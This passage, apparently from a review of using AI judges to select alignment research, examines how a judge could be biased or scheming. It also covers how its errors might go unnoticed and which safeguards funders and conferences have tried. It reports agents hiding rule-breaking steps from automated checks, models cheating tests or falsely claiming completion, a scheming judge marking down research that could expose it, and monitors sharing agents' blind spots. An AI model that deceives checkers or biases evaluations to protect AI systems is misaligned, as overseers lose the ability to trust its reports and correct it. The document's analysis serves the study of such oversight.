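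Carlsmith proposes automating the measurable work first and using it to make the rest easier to evaluate. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise AI systems and understand their internal workings. People could then use the best of these methods to check conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building AI researchers as good as top human experts will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Conceptual research might be easier to automate in some ways, since it does not have to wait for experiments.

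This plan works only if researchers can postpone the conceptual questions, and they usually can't postpone deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods that do well on them. They also warn that benchmarks are only proxies for how a system will behave in real use. If agents start writing the benchmarks too, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a flaw in one benchmark could affect all the later research that tries to improve scores on it.

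### A judge with a stake in the result

An AI judge of alignment proposals helps decide what research people do on systems like itself, which would be a conflict of interest for a human reviewer in the same position.

The judge could be biased without any aims of its own. For example, its training might lead it to rate research on hidden goals as alarmist. A more worrying possibility is scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden goal. A scheming judge could mark down research that might expose it.

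A small bias would be hard to see. Suppose a fifth of proposals are about detecting hidden goals, and the judge marks each of them down by 0.3 standard deviations. These proposals would still win about 42% of comparisons with equally good proposals on other subjects, so no single verdict would look suspicious. But if a funder backed the judge's top tenth, they would receive about 13% of the grants instead of 20%. Detecting the bias from ordinary comparisons would take roughly 280 evenly matched pairs, about three times as many as TASTE contains.

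None of the tests described so far looked for this kind of bias, and the related evidence is indirect. In Baumann and colleagues' study, GPT reviewers tended to raise papers' scores more than the Claude reviewer did after GPT models rewrote the papers. The GPT reviewers may have preferred writing from their own family of models, or they may just have been easier to sway. It is unclear which, because no Claude model rewrote any papers. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating had hidden a rule-breaking step to get past an automated check. This shows that some agents will deceive a checker to raise their scores, but not that they would do so to protect other AI systems.

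Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. He also argues that an AI system may be able to contribute to alignment research without having long-term goals. Comparing two proposals is a short, limited task, so such a system seems well suited to it. These points make deliberate bias less likely, but they don't reduce any bias the judge picked up in training.

### Whether people would notice the errors

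Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could reach confident but wrong conclusions even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Automated alignment research aims to estimate how likely it is that the next AI system is scheming.
2. That estimate depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, which people judge with systematic errors. One of these is deciding how to combine overlapping evidence.
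3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems do it.
4. People will find AI systems' errors harder to notice than human ones.
5. Researchers can't rely on later results to correct these errors, because a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds them.

A developer could therefore release a dangerous system after seeing convincing evidence that it was safe. They also describe choosing research directions as hard to supervise.

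The aim they describe fits a developer deciding whether to release a system. A funder choosing projects is further from that decision. Each project supplies only a small part of the evidence for it, so one bad choice usually matters much less than a wrong final assessment.

The claim that people judge alignment research badly is more convincing for conceptual research than for experiments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, the supposed medium for light, despite a lack of evidence. But physicists abandoned it after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging research that experiments can test, and that this includes much alignment research. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed, but disagreement alone does not show that they shared a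 bias.

Errors that nobody notices are hard to document. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. Testers caught this behaviour, so it is only weak evidence about what escapes them. Liu and colleagues describe a more relevant audit, which looked for problems in AI-written research, such as test data leaking into training. Detection accuracy rose from 53.7% with only the finished paper to 81.5% when the auditor also had records of how the AI system had done the work. Some serious errors are therefore nearly invisible in a paper but can be found in the records behind it.

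Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI systems' errors could be harder to spot than human ones:

- Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not expect, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested.
- Agents built on the same model tend to share errors.
- Agents produce more research than people have time to check.
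- Future AI systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The idea generator that learned to fool its judge supports the first reason, and the correlated errors of current models support the third. The last reason is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet. However, King and Worthington's AI reviews contained far fewer incorrect claims than the human reviews, so AI work is not always less reliable than human work.

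Shared errors matter most when researchers combine their results. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a system is scheming, starting from a 50% chance. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that they all rest on the same false assumption, and so provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 10%. An AI judge that prefers one theory of how AI systems work could fund a set of papers that all share such an assumption, even if each paper were otherwise sound.

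Later results are more likely to correct a judge's mistaken selections than its mistaken rejections. If a funder backs a bad project, the project will often fail visibly and the funder can learn from it. But a good proposal that the judge rejects produces no results to learn from.

### Checking the judge as well as its verdicts

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a physics textbook is accurate, a reader could check its equations or find out who wrote it and how. Most evaluation combines the two. When researchers assess a colleague's work, they often have good reason to believe the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They may have less reason to believe this about an AI system, so they have to check its output more closely.

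People can check little about a judge's verdict on a proposal because nobody has done the research yet, so they have to rely more on evidence about the judge. Carlsmith suggests two main sources of evidence: how an AI system behaves on tasks that people can check, and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. A funder could, for instance, check a judge's forecasts of experiments that have since finished, but skill at forecasting results may not carry over to choosing research directions.

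A more specific test would check whether the judge's stake in the research affects its scores. A funder could make copies of a proposal about monitoring AI systems that differ only in which system the researchers would monitor, such as the judge's own model or a rival's, and compare the judge's scores. A consistent difference would be a warning sign, because the quality of the plan is the same. This would take far fewer comparisons than looking for the bias in ordinary verdicts, though a scheming judge might recognise the test and hide its preference.

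If an AI system might be scheming, Carlsmith would rely on strong checks of its output, and experiments are easier to check this way than conceptual work. By that reasoning, choosing research directions is one of the worst tasks to give such a system.

### Which safeguards people have tried

Human audits are the most familiar safeguard. MIT Solve's staff checked 80 of their tool's decisions, and *FARS* (2026) recruited experts to review the papers its automated research system produced. The papers were also checked against the underlying files, because current AI reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content. No alignment funder has yet reported a random audit of an AI judge's rejections.

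When an AI agent writes a proposal, auditors should also ask how many drafts it scored before submitting one. The best of 1,000 drafts deserves more suspicion than the best of four, especially if the agent scored them with the same judge the funder uses.

Funding some rejected proposals at random would provide better evidence than asking people to reread them, because it would show what the judge had missed. Some funders run lotteries, but they draw from proposals that reviewers have already approved instead of rejected ones. None of the funders discussed so far has reported funding a random sample of an AI judge's rejections.

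If 20% of selected projects succeeded and 10% of rejected ones did, a funder running such a trial would have to support about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agents could make the trial much cheaper for some proposals. At Chen and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour, 48 hours of an agent's work costs about $200, plus computing. But agents can test only measurable ideas this cheaply, so a trial that relied on them would reveal little about the conceptual proposals that a judge may be most likely to overlook.

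Another safeguard is to keep one judge out of training and selection, so that nobody can optimise proposals for it. Hu and Tang did something similar, scoring their models' instructions on 64 questions they had not used for selection. This removed the average overstatement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. A funder could have a second judge score the winners, but could not use its scores to choose them, because proposers would then have a reason to optimise for that judge too.

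Chen and colleagues combined several safeguards. They hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents, then used it to pick which of the leading methods to test further. Because that choice could favour methods that had scored well by chance, they also ran a final test that was not used for selection. Agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The monitor caught some cheating, but it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could have had the same weaknesses.

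Conferences are testing AI assistance more cautiously. According to Baumann and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Senior reviewers then rated the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, each reviewer had received. EMNLP 2026 showed AI reviews only to authors, after they had answered the human reviewers, and then asked them how accurate the AI reviews were. These trials should show whether AI helps with reviewing, but neither tests what happens when authors write for an AI judge that picks the winners.

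Baumann and colleagues want organisers to have testers try to manipulate any AI reviewer before it is used, and to publish its prompt and model version so that outsiders can check it. For a funder, these two aims conflict, because applicants could use the published prompt to practise on the same judge. The funder could instead publish the details after each funding round and change the judge before the next.
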